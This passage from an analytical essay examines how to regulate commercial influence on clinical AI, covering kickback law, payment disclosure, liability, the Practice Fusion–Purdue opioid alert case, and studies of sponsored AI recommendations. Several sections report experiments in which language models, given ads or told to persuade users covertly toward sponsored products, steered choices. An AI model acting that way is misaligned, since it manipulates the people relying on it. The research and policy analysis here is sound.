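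For example, under the AMA's approach, software that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes could get permission to do that one job and would lose it if its performance slipped. Under the Cicero bill, the company behind the software would become a healthcare provider with its own patients, and could bill insurers and seek a wider range of work. The AMA restated its objection in November, announcing new policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

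The AMA's approach needs no waiver of the corporate practice ban, because no company practises medicine. It is weaker on commercial influence, since a test of whether software adjusts insulin safely would not reveal that it favours one manufacturer's insulin over an equally good rival. The Cicero bill at least puts a duty of loyalty on the company that profits. An AMA-style permission would need a similar condition on the vendor, or a separate law, though the AMA's later brief on liability does divide responsibility among developers, health systems and physicians.

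### Whose interests the bill serves

The bill's drafters insist that regulation should protect public health, not the economic interests of traditional professions. Bihorac makes a similar charge against the bill, arguing that its cap on damages, voting rule and insurance provisions plainly serve AI companies. The cap limits compensation for harms such as pain and suffering during the provisional period, except in cases such as gross negligence. Insurers could not refuse to pay for a covered service solely because a licensed AI company delivered it, although under the bill's terms this is not a coverage mandate.

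The institute has been fairly open about this aim, promising "legal certainty for investors" and new openings for start-ups in its January memo, *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026). Bihorac also objects that a physician's licence binds a person whom a board can question about a decision, whereas under the bill, software makes the decision and the company's medical director is largely shielded from liability for it.

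A bill can serve its backers and still protect patients. The corporate practice ban also served the physicians who lobbied for it. The more serious problem is that the rules would be hard to tighten. Any rule that materially restricts what licensed AI companies may do, or makes it materially harder to enter the market, needs six votes on a nine-member board. The governor appoints the members and can remove them at any time. Only four seats are reserved for clinicians, and another four go to people with expertise in fields such as health technology and AI, who could block a new restriction on their own.

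The state must also produce substantial evidence of a risk to patient safety. Steering often poses no such risk. A patient who pays $40 instead of $25 for the same drug loses money but is in no medical danger. If a company persuaded a court that a stricter steering rule was a material restriction, the regulator might be unable to adopt it, even if many patients were overpaying.

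## The case for regulating payments and products instead of control

The least disruptive reform would leave ownership and control alone. Its supporters attribute the harm to particular payments and design choices, such as a drug maker's fee for a higher ranking or a laboratory's tests that are already ticked. The law can ban some of these and require disclosure of others without settling who controls a medical practice.

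An investigator can find out from contracts and bank records whether a drug maker paid for a ranking, but it is hard to determine whether a vendor "controls" a physician through software. A payment rule also covers conflicts that the corporate practice ban ignores. If a group of physicians owned an AI vendor and took a drug maker's money, licensed people would be in charge, as the ban requires, but patients would be no better off.

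No one has put the whole approach into a single bill, and its parts are at very different stages. Federal kickback law is decades old, while the AMA published its plan for sharing liability only in October 2026.

### Kickbacks

The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony, with up to ten years in prison, to pay for business that government health programmes fund. A prosecutor has to prove four things:

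1. Someone offered, paid, asked for or received something of value, which can be cash, a rebate or a free service.
2. At least one purpose was to induce or reward a referral, a purchase, an order or a recommendation.
3. Medicare, Medicaid or another federal health programme could pay for the item.
4. The person acted knowingly and wilfully, which means knowing that the conduct was wrong, though not necessarily knowing about this statute.

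The federal Anti-Kickback Statute can apply to AI vendors because it covers payments to anyone who recommends a product, with or without a medical licence. Suppose a drug maker pays a vendor $2 million a year to list its arthritis drug first, and some of the patients are on Medicare. The drug maker commits a crime by offering the money for that purpose, and so does the vendor by taking it. Prosecutors need not show that the physician who reads the answer knew about the deal, or that any prescription changed. Federal prosecutors used the statute this way in 2020 against Practice Fusion, a health records company.

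A vendor that charged sponsors only the going rate might still be liable. Emmert (2026) reports in *Wade's Health Law Highlights for May 19, 2026* that, according to the health department's inspector general, liability depends on what the parties intended, and fair market value is "not a dispositive defense". Overpaying still makes a case easier to bring. In May 2026 Modern Nuclear, which provides mobile PET scans, agreed to pay $8.3 million to resolve allegations that it had paid inflated fees to the cardiologists who referred patients to it.

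The statute has gaps, though. It protects federal money, so a scheme confined to privately insured patients can fall outside it, though a state kickback law may apply. Affiliated products are a bigger problem. If a vendor owns the laboratory whose tests its software recommends, no outside sponsor has paid anyone, so a prosecutor would struggle to identify a kickback. Law and accounting have no close equivalent of the statute.

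### Advertising to clinicians

Ordinary advertising is harder to classify than a paid ranking. Drug makers have bought pages in medical journals for generations, and a labelled banner beside an AI answer looks much the same. A fee that rises with each prescription looks more like a kickback. A cautious lawyer would hesitate to approve many arrangements between these two, such as a sponsored answer that appears only when a physician asks about a particular disease.

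Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require prescription drug advertisements to be truthful, not misleading, and fairly balanced between benefits and risks, whether they address patients or physicians. The rules apply to the drug's maker and those who act for it, which could include a vendor that writes sponsored text. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, treats advertising that looks like independent content as potentially deceptive. A vendor that hid a sponsor's message in an apparently neutral summary could face action from the commission even if every sentence was true.

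A labelled, accurate advertisement shown at the moment of prescribing can satisfy all of these rules. It can list the side effects of the sponsor's drug but omit a cheaper rival, because "balance" concerns the advertised drug's risks, not its competitors' merits. The FDA could regulate some AI tools more directly as medical devices, but Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, notes that much of the AI in health care does not meet that definition. Device review also focuses mainly on safety and effectiveness, so it would seldom reveal steering toward a sponsor's product.

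### Payment disclosure

Congress created Open Payments in 2010 as a public federal database of what drug and device companies give to clinicians. Manufacturers must report payments and gifts above a small threshold that they give to physicians and teaching hospitals, along with any stake a physician holds in the company. Anyone can look up a doctor by name.

AI vendors are not among the recipients the law covers. A $150 dinner that a drug maker buys for a physician goes into the database, but a $2 million payment to an AI vendor to influence thousands of physicians does not, unless part of the money passes through to a clinician. The programme dates from a time when companies that wanted to influence prescribing paid the prescribers.

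Some vendors do have to report their payments, because a company counts as a manufacturer if it makes a device that needs FDA clearance or approval and that Medicare or Medicaid pays for, even as part of a larger fee. A vendor of cleared radiology software may have to report its consulting fees to radiologists, for example. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, a law firm's guide, puts the number of AI-enabled devices with FDA authorisation at more than 1,400 by March 2026, so this may affect a fair number of companies. A company that makes only a literature assistant doesn't have to report, because it has no such device.

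Closing this gap would take a fairly simple law. In 2018 Congress added nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians to the list of recipients, and it could also add companies that supply decision support. Researchers could then compare a sponsor's payments to a vendor with how often the vendor's users prescribe the sponsor's drugs.

### What certified health records must reveal

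The federal health department certifies electronic health record systems, and hospitals and physicians who don't use a certified one can lose Medicare income. Since the start of 2025, developers of certified systems have had to disclose details of the predictive tools they supply with them, including AI. Healthcare Dive reported when the rule was finalised that selected users should be able to see a tool's purpose, its known risks and how its developer maintains it. People in the industry call this information a "model card".

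The rule requires some disclosure of funding. One of the 31 items on its list for predictive tools is the funding source for the technical work of developing the tool. If a drug maker paid to build an alert, the card should name the company. But if the company started paying for placement after the alert was finished, the developer could argue that this was not development funding. The requirement also covers only tools that the developer supplies as part of its certified system, so it doesn't cover an assistant that a physician opens in a browser.

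Even this may not last, because the responsible office, ASTP/ONC, has proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would remove the model card requirements. It published the proposal on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026 (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025). According to Holland & Knight (2026), the model card duties would end on the day a final rule appears, while some other cuts would wait until January 2027. Baker Donelson's guide, from around mid-2026, still treats HTI-5 as a proposal. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* tells developers to keep their disclosures in place until the rule is final.

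According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason has some force, since few physicians will read 31 fields before writing a prescription. But the funding entry is most useful to people who buy and investigate software, so clinical utility is the wrong measure of its value. The office could shorten the card but keep that entry and extend it to current sponsors.

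### Liability shared by role

Disclosure rules don't settle who pays when a patient is hurt. On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a brief on liability for clinical AI that would assign responsibility by "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm", as Nonalgorithmic quotes it. In *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, Vaidya (2026) summarises the AMA's complaint that physicians can't be the barrier between AI and patients when so much about the software is outside their control.

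Under current law, the physician is the easiest person to sue. In most states, the provider remains responsible when something goes wrong with an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body (Tanner 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). A malpractice plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty, breached it and caused an injury as a result. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation hosted by a malpractice insurance provider, raises the question of whether a developer owes patients any duty when a clinician stands between them.

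Product liability law is another option, allowing claims that a design was defective or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. But courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and the maker of a drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the physician. Contracts can also protect developers from liability. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The psychiatrist Silvertooth (2026), in *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor*, warns colleagues that they have probably clicked through similar terms.

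| Party | Responsible in the AMA's brief for | Position under current law |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | What it designs and builds | Duty to patients uncertain; licence terms may shift responsibility to clinicians |
| Health system | Where and how it uses the tool | Often liable as the provider of care |
| Physician | Clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise | Liable for substandard care, even if software suggested it |

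In November the AMA, a physicians' lobby that wants its members to pay less, asked for federal and state laws that would shield physicians who use an AI product as intended and require vendors to carry insurance and disclose their products' limits. But people with less at stake have made similar points. When the FSMB put responsibility on physicians in 2024, the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen told Law360 that hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly should bear some of it. Vendors may also be starting to accept a share, since Doctronic, which is testing prescription renewals in Utah, has taken out malpractice insurance.

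The brief's three criteria work well for steering. In the earlier example of the physician whose AI assistant left out the cheapest arthritis drug, the vendor decided how the assistant selects treatments, knew who was sponsoring it and could have stopped the omission. None of this was true of the physician, so on the AMA's reasoning the vendor should bear most of the responsibility for any harm.

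The word "harm" is the problem, because a patient who has only overpaid has no malpractice claim to divide. Bills in Congress mostly share this problem. According to Baker Donelson, the AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would let people sue developers over defective designs, failures to warn and broken express warranties. A discussion draft of March 2026 goes further and treats anyone who "substantially modifies" a system as a developer. Under that draft, a hospital that had its software rewritten to favour its own specialists might share the developer's liability, but only if someone was hurt.

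### What a buyer can demand

A hospital or law firm doesn't have to wait for legislation, because it can refuse to buy software on bad terms. Baker Donelson recommends notice of updates, a right to pause the software or return to an earlier version, audit rights and limits on how the vendor uses data. Its list has no ban on sponsored ranking, so a buyer worried about steering would have to add one. Four terms would cover most of the ground:

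- The vendor takes nothing of value from any company in return for how its software selects, orders or describes that company's products, and it discloses every affiliate whose products may appear.
- The vendor gives notice, say 30 days, before it changes the model, the prompts or the default settings, and the buyer can refuse or reverse the change.
- The buyer may inspect logs and contracts with sponsors, and may test the software as often as it likes.
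- On leaving, the buyer receives its records and logs in a usable format and the vendor deletes its own copies.

Audit rights are only as useful as the tests the buyer runs. A hospital could keep 200 standard questions for which the same two drugs are equally suitable answers, and ask the AI those questions again after each update. If the AI listed one drug first 90 times before an update and 130 times after it, the change would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the hospital could demand an explanation. The hospital also needs the right to leave with its data, because otherwise it has little leverage when it finds something wrong.

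However, a psychiatrist in solo practice can't negotiate the way a large hospital chain can, and must accept the standard terms or do without the product. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* reports that vendors may resist making broad promises of this kind to clients, especially where they use a client's data to improve models for others.

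Buyers also don't always ask for the right things. Emmert reports that Ontario's auditor general tested all 20 of the AI note-writing tools approved for the province's clinicians, and every one produced inaccurate or incomplete notes. Accuracy had counted for 4% of a vendor's score and a presence in Ontario for 30%. If a government can give accuracy so little weight when buying medical software, hospitals probably won't look for commercial bias unprompted. One remedy is to put the terms into a standard that many buyers follow. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, already runs a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI, and it could make a ban on sponsored ranking a condition of certification.

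Contracts can't help with software that a hospital never bought. Baker Donelson cites a finding that staff in 40% of hospitals use AI tools without approval.

### Does the incentive survive?

Critics of this approach say that disclosure and lawsuits don't change the vendor's motive. If a vendor earns $2 million a year from a sponsor and has a 5% chance of losing a case over the deal, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million for each year of payments to make the deal unprofitable on average. Lawsuits are too rare to create that kind of risk, since even in ordinary medicine few negligent injuries become claims, according to NSO's presentation.

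Disclosure can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When the experimenters revealed this conflict, the advisers exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt the volunteers had been fairly warned, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Estimating the value of coins is very different from prescribing, but a small "sponsored" label may well protect the vendor better than the patient.

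Defenders can reply that kickback law forbids the payment as well as exposing it, and gives insiders a reason to report it. A claim on the government that results from a kickback counts as a false claim. The government can recover three times its loss, and a whistleblower who brings the case can keep a share. Steering inside a model may be invisible to patients, but a sponsorship deal leaves invoices and emails, and the sales staff who negotiated it know what it was for.

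Two legal disputes could weaken this reply. Emmert reports that four drug makers have asked a federal appeals court to reconsider whether whistleblower suits are constitutional at all. Courts also disagree about what "results from" means. By early 2025, federal appeals courts in Boston, Cincinnati and St Louis required proof that the claim would not have included the item without the kickback, while the Philadelphia court accepted a looser link between the kickback and the claim.

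In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 patients received the sponsor's drug, instead of 500. If Medicare paid $3,000 for each prescription, the government might claim triple damages on all 600 under the looser test, or $5.4 million. Under the stricter test, it could claim triple damages on at most the extra 100, or $900,000, and it would have to prove its case without being able to identify any of those patients. Criminal charges avoid this problem, but prosecutors bring far fewer of them.

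Kickback law also fails where the vendor owns what it recommends. Defenders could borrow here from the Stark Law, which bars physicians from sending Medicare patients for certain services to businesses in which they have a financial interest, whatever their intentions. A version for software would forbid a tool to recommend its owner's products unless an exception applied. This would give supporters of the ban the fixed rule they want, and no regulator would have to decide who controlled the practice. Much would depend on the exceptions. The Stark Law has accumulated dozens, and the Cicero bill's allowance for "enhanced convenience" would be broad enough to exempt most affiliated pharmacies.

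## Whether vendors' commercial interests reach professional decisions

All three reforms assume that a vendor's income can change what professionals do. The best evidence is the Practice Fusion case, in which the company confessed. Experimenters have also measured how much an advertisement can change a language model's recommendations and how much a model can influence its users. Commercial steering is a plausible risk in the AI assistants that physicians now consult every day, but nobody has yet shown that it is happening.

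### What Practice Fusion did

Practice Fusion gave its electronic health record to doctors' offices for free and earned part of its income from drug companies, which paid it to build alerts that appeared while a clinician was seeing a patient. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company accepted as true, describes the sale of one of these alerts to an opioid maker called "Pharma Co. X". The Department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies* identifies the buyer as Purdue, the maker of OxyContin.

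Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in 2013. One early idea, which they dropped, was an alert to help doctors screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse. By 2015, doctors worried about addiction were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered Purdue a way to counteract the trend. Practice Fusion's staff estimated that an alert about pain would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue, a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost. They knew it was unlawful to sell an alert on that basis. The director handling the account wrote, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal." The staff would explain the return on investment in person.

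Under the contract, which took effect in March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for a study of past records. Under its terms, the project was to follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of Purdue's products.

Purdue's marketers then helped design the alert. One of them asked for a box that clinicians could tick to show they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid, expecting it to prompt them to reconsider the treatment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved the change. That March, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised clinicians to start with immediate-release opioids, at the lowest effective dose, and to prefer other treatments for chronic pain. People at both companies read this advice but left it out of the alert.

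The finished product had three prompts:

1. Record a pain score.
2. Complete a longer pain questionnaire, if the patient had repeatedly scored four or more out of ten or had a diagnosis of chronic pain.
3. Choose a follow-up plan from a menu.

The menu's nine entries presented opioids, including extended-release ones, as equal alternatives to physical therapy and ordinary painkillers, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. The menu didn't name Purdue or any of its brands, but Purdue stood to benefit anyway. It had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids.

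The alert ran from July 2016 until the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. In its first five months it reached 97,000 clinicians. In December 2016, Practice Fusion reported to Purdue "a general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. The same presentation showed that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain, the lowest share of any group. A lawyer for Purdue had doubts and considered pausing the programme, but it continued for more than two years.

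Clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. The Department of Justice gives no figure for the difference, and the comparison is rough because the later prompts appeared for patients in pain, whose doctors would prescribe more opioids anyway. The case therefore proves the payment, the motive and the commercial design of the alerts. The alerts probably increased prescribing, but nobody has published by how much.

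The company itself forecast an extra 2,777 patients across 97,000 clinicians, or about one for every 35 clinicians, so a single chart could reveal little. According to the Department of Justice, Practice Fusion also failed to disclose the scheme, even after prosecutors had formally demanded documents about Purdue.

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including about $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $118.6 million in civil settlements, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The company admitted taking kickbacks from the opioid maker. The civil settlements also covered unproven allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts and about the company obtaining federal certification for its software by deceit. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charges on several conditions, including that an independent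 body approve any future sponsored alert before clinicians saw it.

Purdue pleaded guilty that November, and its chairman admitted that one purpose of the alert was to sell more opioids. A court sentenced the company in April 2026, almost ten years after the alert went live (Department of Justice, 2026).

Practice Fusion's software used a fixed rule with a menu, not AI in the modern sense, and anyone could have photographed the screen and compared it with the guidelines. The case also bears on the proposal that physicians should approve a vendor's clinical content. Practice Fusion already had a chief medical officer who signed off on the change, so such a requirement would need to specify who pays the approver and what the approver must know about the subject.

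### Who pays for physicians' AI assistants

Practice Fusion's free, sponsored model is still in use. OpenEvidence, a literature assistant, is free for verified American clinicians. Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* describes it as supported by advertising and venture capital, with content from partners such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the JAMA journals. According to MedCity News (2026), OpenEvidence makes its money by selling advertisements to drug companies.

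OpenEvidence has grown very fast. eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation* reported that over 40% of US physicians used it and that its 2025 revenue was $100 million. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, reported for a Swedish business site that by October 2026 two-thirds of American physicians used it and investors valued it at $15 billion.

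Doximity, an online network for physicians that offers AI tools, also earns most of its money from advertising. The research firm Sacra estimated its revenue in mid-2025 at $570 million a year, about 80% of it from ads. UpToDate, the reference work that OpenEvidence competes with, sells subscriptions instead of depending on sponsors.

Sacra's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity* estimates that advertisers pay $70 to more than $150 per thousand views by physicians, compared with $5 to $15 on ordinary social media. If one extra patient on a drug were worth $3,000 to its maker, an advertisement at $150 per thousand views, or 15 cents each, would pay for itself by adding one patient for every 20,000 views. The high price therefore shows that sponsors expect some effect on prescribing, but the effect could be very small.

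Other research suggests that commercial interests have some effect on professional decisions. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) examined the records of nearly 280,000 physicians. Those who had accepted even one meal from a drug's maker, typically worth less than $20, prescribed that drug more often than those who hadn't. Companies may have chosen to feed doctors who already liked their drugs, so the study doesn't prove that the meals increased prescribing.

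The most important question about an AI assistant is whether sponsors can influence its answers. eWeek describes OpenEvidence's advertisements as short videos matched to what the doctor is searching for. On that description, the sponsor buys space beside the answer but has no say in its wording. Companies that offer general chatbots, which physicians also use, have made similar promises. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the official positions of the main services as of May. OpenAI may show advertisements below ChatGPT's responses to people on its free and cheapest plans, while Anthropic has pledged that Claude will carry no advertisements and that advertisers will not influence its responses.

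Outsiders could test such a separation, but apparently nobody has published an independent test for OpenEvidence or Doximity. Such a test is becoming more important. Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that in December 2026 OpenEvidence began offering hospitals free, systemwide deployment inside their electronic records. There, the tool could draw on the patient's details and appear at the moment of ordering, which is what made Practice Fusion's alert valuable to Purdue. Nothing suggests that OpenEvidence has sold influence over its answers, but its new offer combines free software, income from drug companies and a place in the record, the same features that gave Practice Fusion the opportunity to sell influence.

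A drug maker can also influence an assistant without paying its vendor. In *The invisible influencer*, Everson (2026) encourages drug companies to ask how visible their evidence is when AI tools answer important scientific questions. Everson was writing for an agency that handles these companies' medical communications. A company that publishes more papers in the journals the assistant searches may appear in more answers. The vendor might not know, and none of the three reforms would treat this influence as misconduct.

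### What an advertisement does to a model

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested what happens to AI models' treatment recommendations when advertising is not kept separate from them. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes the experiment, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in November. The team gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians. Sometimes a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement came immediately before the case, and everything else stayed the same.

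Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. The advertisements didn't clearly increase recommendations for unsuitable treatments. They mostly changed which acceptable drug the models chose, and a malpractice claim can't address that kind of influence.

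The models' answers seldom revealed the influence. In a subset written as free text, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, although more repeated its claims. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), on the French site iamedicale.org, answers choosing the promoted drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers.

Its breakdown by company is more encouraging. The effect exceeded 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, but the three most advanced Claude models showed no net effect. Susceptibility therefore seems to depend on how a company builds its model, so a hospital could ask for the results of such a test before buying one.

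In the experiment, the researchers put the advertisement into the text that the model read, but a vendor that shows a video beside the answer can keep the video out of the model's input. The finding applies more directly to software that reads web pages or documents for a physician and may take in advertising along with the facts. The researchers didn't study whether any physician prescribed differently.

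### What a sponsored model does to its users

An advertisement that happens to be in the text is a weaker influence than an instruction from the vendor. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested such instructions on 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book from a large catalogue. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so those books were no better than the rest, and someone ignoring the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

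| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

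Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, but telling the chatbot to promote them led people to choose them at nearly three times the rate on the search page. Only 22.3% of the people in the plain persuasion group noticed any bias. The warning and labels lowered the rate by less than six percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. This result weighs against relying on disclosure alone, and it agrees with the older experiment on advisers and jars of coins.

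The chatbot that hid its intentions was less persuasive than the open one, so a vendor that wanted to avoid detection would sell less. But the 40 per cent rate for the chatbot that hid its intentions was still about double the chance rate.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to medicine. Choosing a novel is a matter of taste, and a reader has little reason to resist a friendly suggestion. Physicians have training, guidelines and legal duties, and they can check a reference. But they are often in a hurry, and the choice between two equally suitable drugs may feel as unimportant as the choice between two novels. Salvi and colleagues didn't test professionals, so their results show that the mechanism works but not how strong it would be in a clinic.

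Users may be able to counter a sponsor's influence by first asking for a neutral table of the options. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced an earlier experiment in which models recommended flights under instructions that favoured a sponsor. The ten openly available models chose the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user asked for the table first. The rate for two older OpenAI models fell from 53% to zero.

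A physician could do the same by asking for every suitable drug, with its price, before asking for a recommendation. But the flight models were given all the options. If a vendor's search never retrieved the cheapest arthritis drug, the table would leave it out too.

Models can also favour expensive products with no sponsor involved. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, reports on a *Nature Health* paper from a Japanese-led team, which found that five leading models strongly preferred familiar brands to alternatives with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, their choices would have raised spending on medicines substantially. The likely cause is that well-known brands appear more often online. Patients who overpay are harmed whether or not a sponsor is involved, but an investigator who finds that a tool favours a costly brand can't assume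 that the brand's manufacturer paid for that preference.

### AI notes and larger bills

Note-writing tools raise a different worry, because their vendors rarely need a drug company's money. They sell to practices, which will pay more for a tool that increases their income. How much an American practice can bill for an office visit depends largely on the complexity of the problems recorded in the physician's note. Medicare's private plans also receive more money for patients with more serious diagnoses on file, and some share it with the practices.

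Bills seem to rise after practices adopt AI scribes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) report in *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* that at Riverside Health, a hospital system in Virginia, physicians' billable work rose by 11% and the number of recorded diagnoses that affect payment rose by 14% per visit. At Texas Oncology, the average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Neither organisation's figures come from a randomised trial, and organisations pleased with a new tool are more likely to publish their results.

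*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren et al., 2026) used a stronger comparison, between physicians who adopted a tool and colleagues who didn't. Adopters gained about 1.8 relative value units a week, Medicare's measure of physicians' services, and saw about 0.8 more patients. An ordinary office visit is worth one to two units of physician work, so the extra patients could account for most of that gain. Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims.

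The innocent explanation is that the tools record work that used to go unbilled. Suppose a physician sees a patient about diabetes and also adjusts a drug for kidney disease. A tired physician typing notes in the evening might mention only the diabetes, while software that transcribes the whole conversation records both, and the larger bill is correct. But suppose the patient mentions a depression that ended ten years ago, the software lists it as a current diagnosis, and the physician signs without noticing. That may also raise the bill, and the two notes look the same in the billing data.

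Someone would have to go back to recordings of visits to tell whether the tool corrected underbilling or inflated the bills. Independent coders could listen to a random sample from before and after the tool arrived, without knowing which were which, and decide what billing each visit justified. Comparing their decisions with the actual bills would show whether the old bills were too low or the new ones too high. Vendors often delete recordings after a short time, so a regulator would have to arrange the review in advance.

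Even if some of the increase is improper, the corporate practice ban is poorly suited to addressing it. The ban is based on the assumption that a lay company pulls the physician away from the patient. Here the vendor, the practice and often the physician all gain from a larger bill, while insurers and patients pay. One product can also span categories. OpenEvidence now has a billing-code feature, and datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* advises readers to judge it separately from the product's search.

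### The case that steering is rare

Sceptics can fairly point out that few cases have been proven. Practice Fusion was the first health records vendor to face criminal charges. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of research on medical information from AI, found only two studies in consumer health that looked at commercial structure or repeated selection of brands, and neither showed systematic commercial steering. In a commentary, *Advertising and large language models*, Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026) warn ophthalmologists that advertising may affect patients' choices through these systems, but they are describing what could happen.

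Vendors also have a lot to lose if sponsors influence their answers. OpenEvidence depends on physicians' trust and on licences from leading journals, whose publishers would be embarrassed if their articles were used to promote a sponsor's product. A rival could win its users by advertising that it takes no money from drug companies, as subscription services already can. Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of advertising suggests that at least one large company sees commercial value in doing without it. A vendor that can earn $100 million a year from labelled videos has little reason to risk a felony charge by also selling influence over its answers.

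This argument is strongest against crude steering, such as recommending a bad drug, because physicians would notice and leave. It is weaker when the sponsor's drug is a good choice, because a vendor's reputation suffers only from what customers can see. Most people in the book experiment noticed nothing, and the altered recommendations in the Mount Sinai study looked medically sound. Practice Fusion showed its alert to tens of thousands of clinicians for nearly three years.

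The review's finding is also weaker support than it sounds, because two studies can't establish that something is rare. The same review found evidence in other fields that AI systems favour their makers. Coding models tended to choose particular providers and sometimes replaced a service the user had asked for. Models recommending AI products ranked their owners' products about 0.2 places higher than benchmarks justified. This last effect is small, and the review warns against assuming effects of the same size in health.

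Open corruption of clinical AI is probably uncommon, but a slight bias toward sponsors could be widespread without anyone knowing. No study has yet traced the whole path from a sponsor's payment, through an AI assistant's answer, to a physician's prescription.

A vendor could run that study fairly cheaply. It could stop showing one drug's advertisements to a random half of its physicians, then use insurance claims to compare what the two halves prescribed. If physicians normally prescribe the drug to 50% of suitable patients, the study would need roughly 385 patients in each half to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 60%. Detecting a rise to 52% would take about 9,800 in each half. Patients of the same physician tend to receive similar treatment, so the study would need more patients than this, but a service used by two-thirds of American physicians could easily supply them.

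The study should also compare the answers the two halves received to the same questions. If prescribing changed while the answers stayed the same, the advertisement was responsible, and rules on advertising would be enough. If the answers changed too, the separation had failed, and the case for putting duties on the vendor itself would be much stronger.

Some of this evidence may already exist in company files. Practice Fusion's staff promised Purdue that they would count switches from one type of opioid to the other, and an employee complained that the client kept returning to "Rx lift", the trade's term for extra prescriptions. Drug companies that spend heavily on advertising in AI assistants presumably still want to know what they get for it. A prosecutor or attorney general could demand any reports on those results without a new law.

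## Whether professionals can overrule the software

If a vendor slants its recommendations, the physician can still reject them. The corporate practice ban assumes that a doctor who takes no orders from a lay company will judge independently, and an AI vendor gives no orders. Yet in experiments, physicians often follow bad software advice that they are free to ignore. They also do better on average with AI than without it, so teaching them to distrust it would harm patients too.

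### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should have led to a different answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that tested for it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

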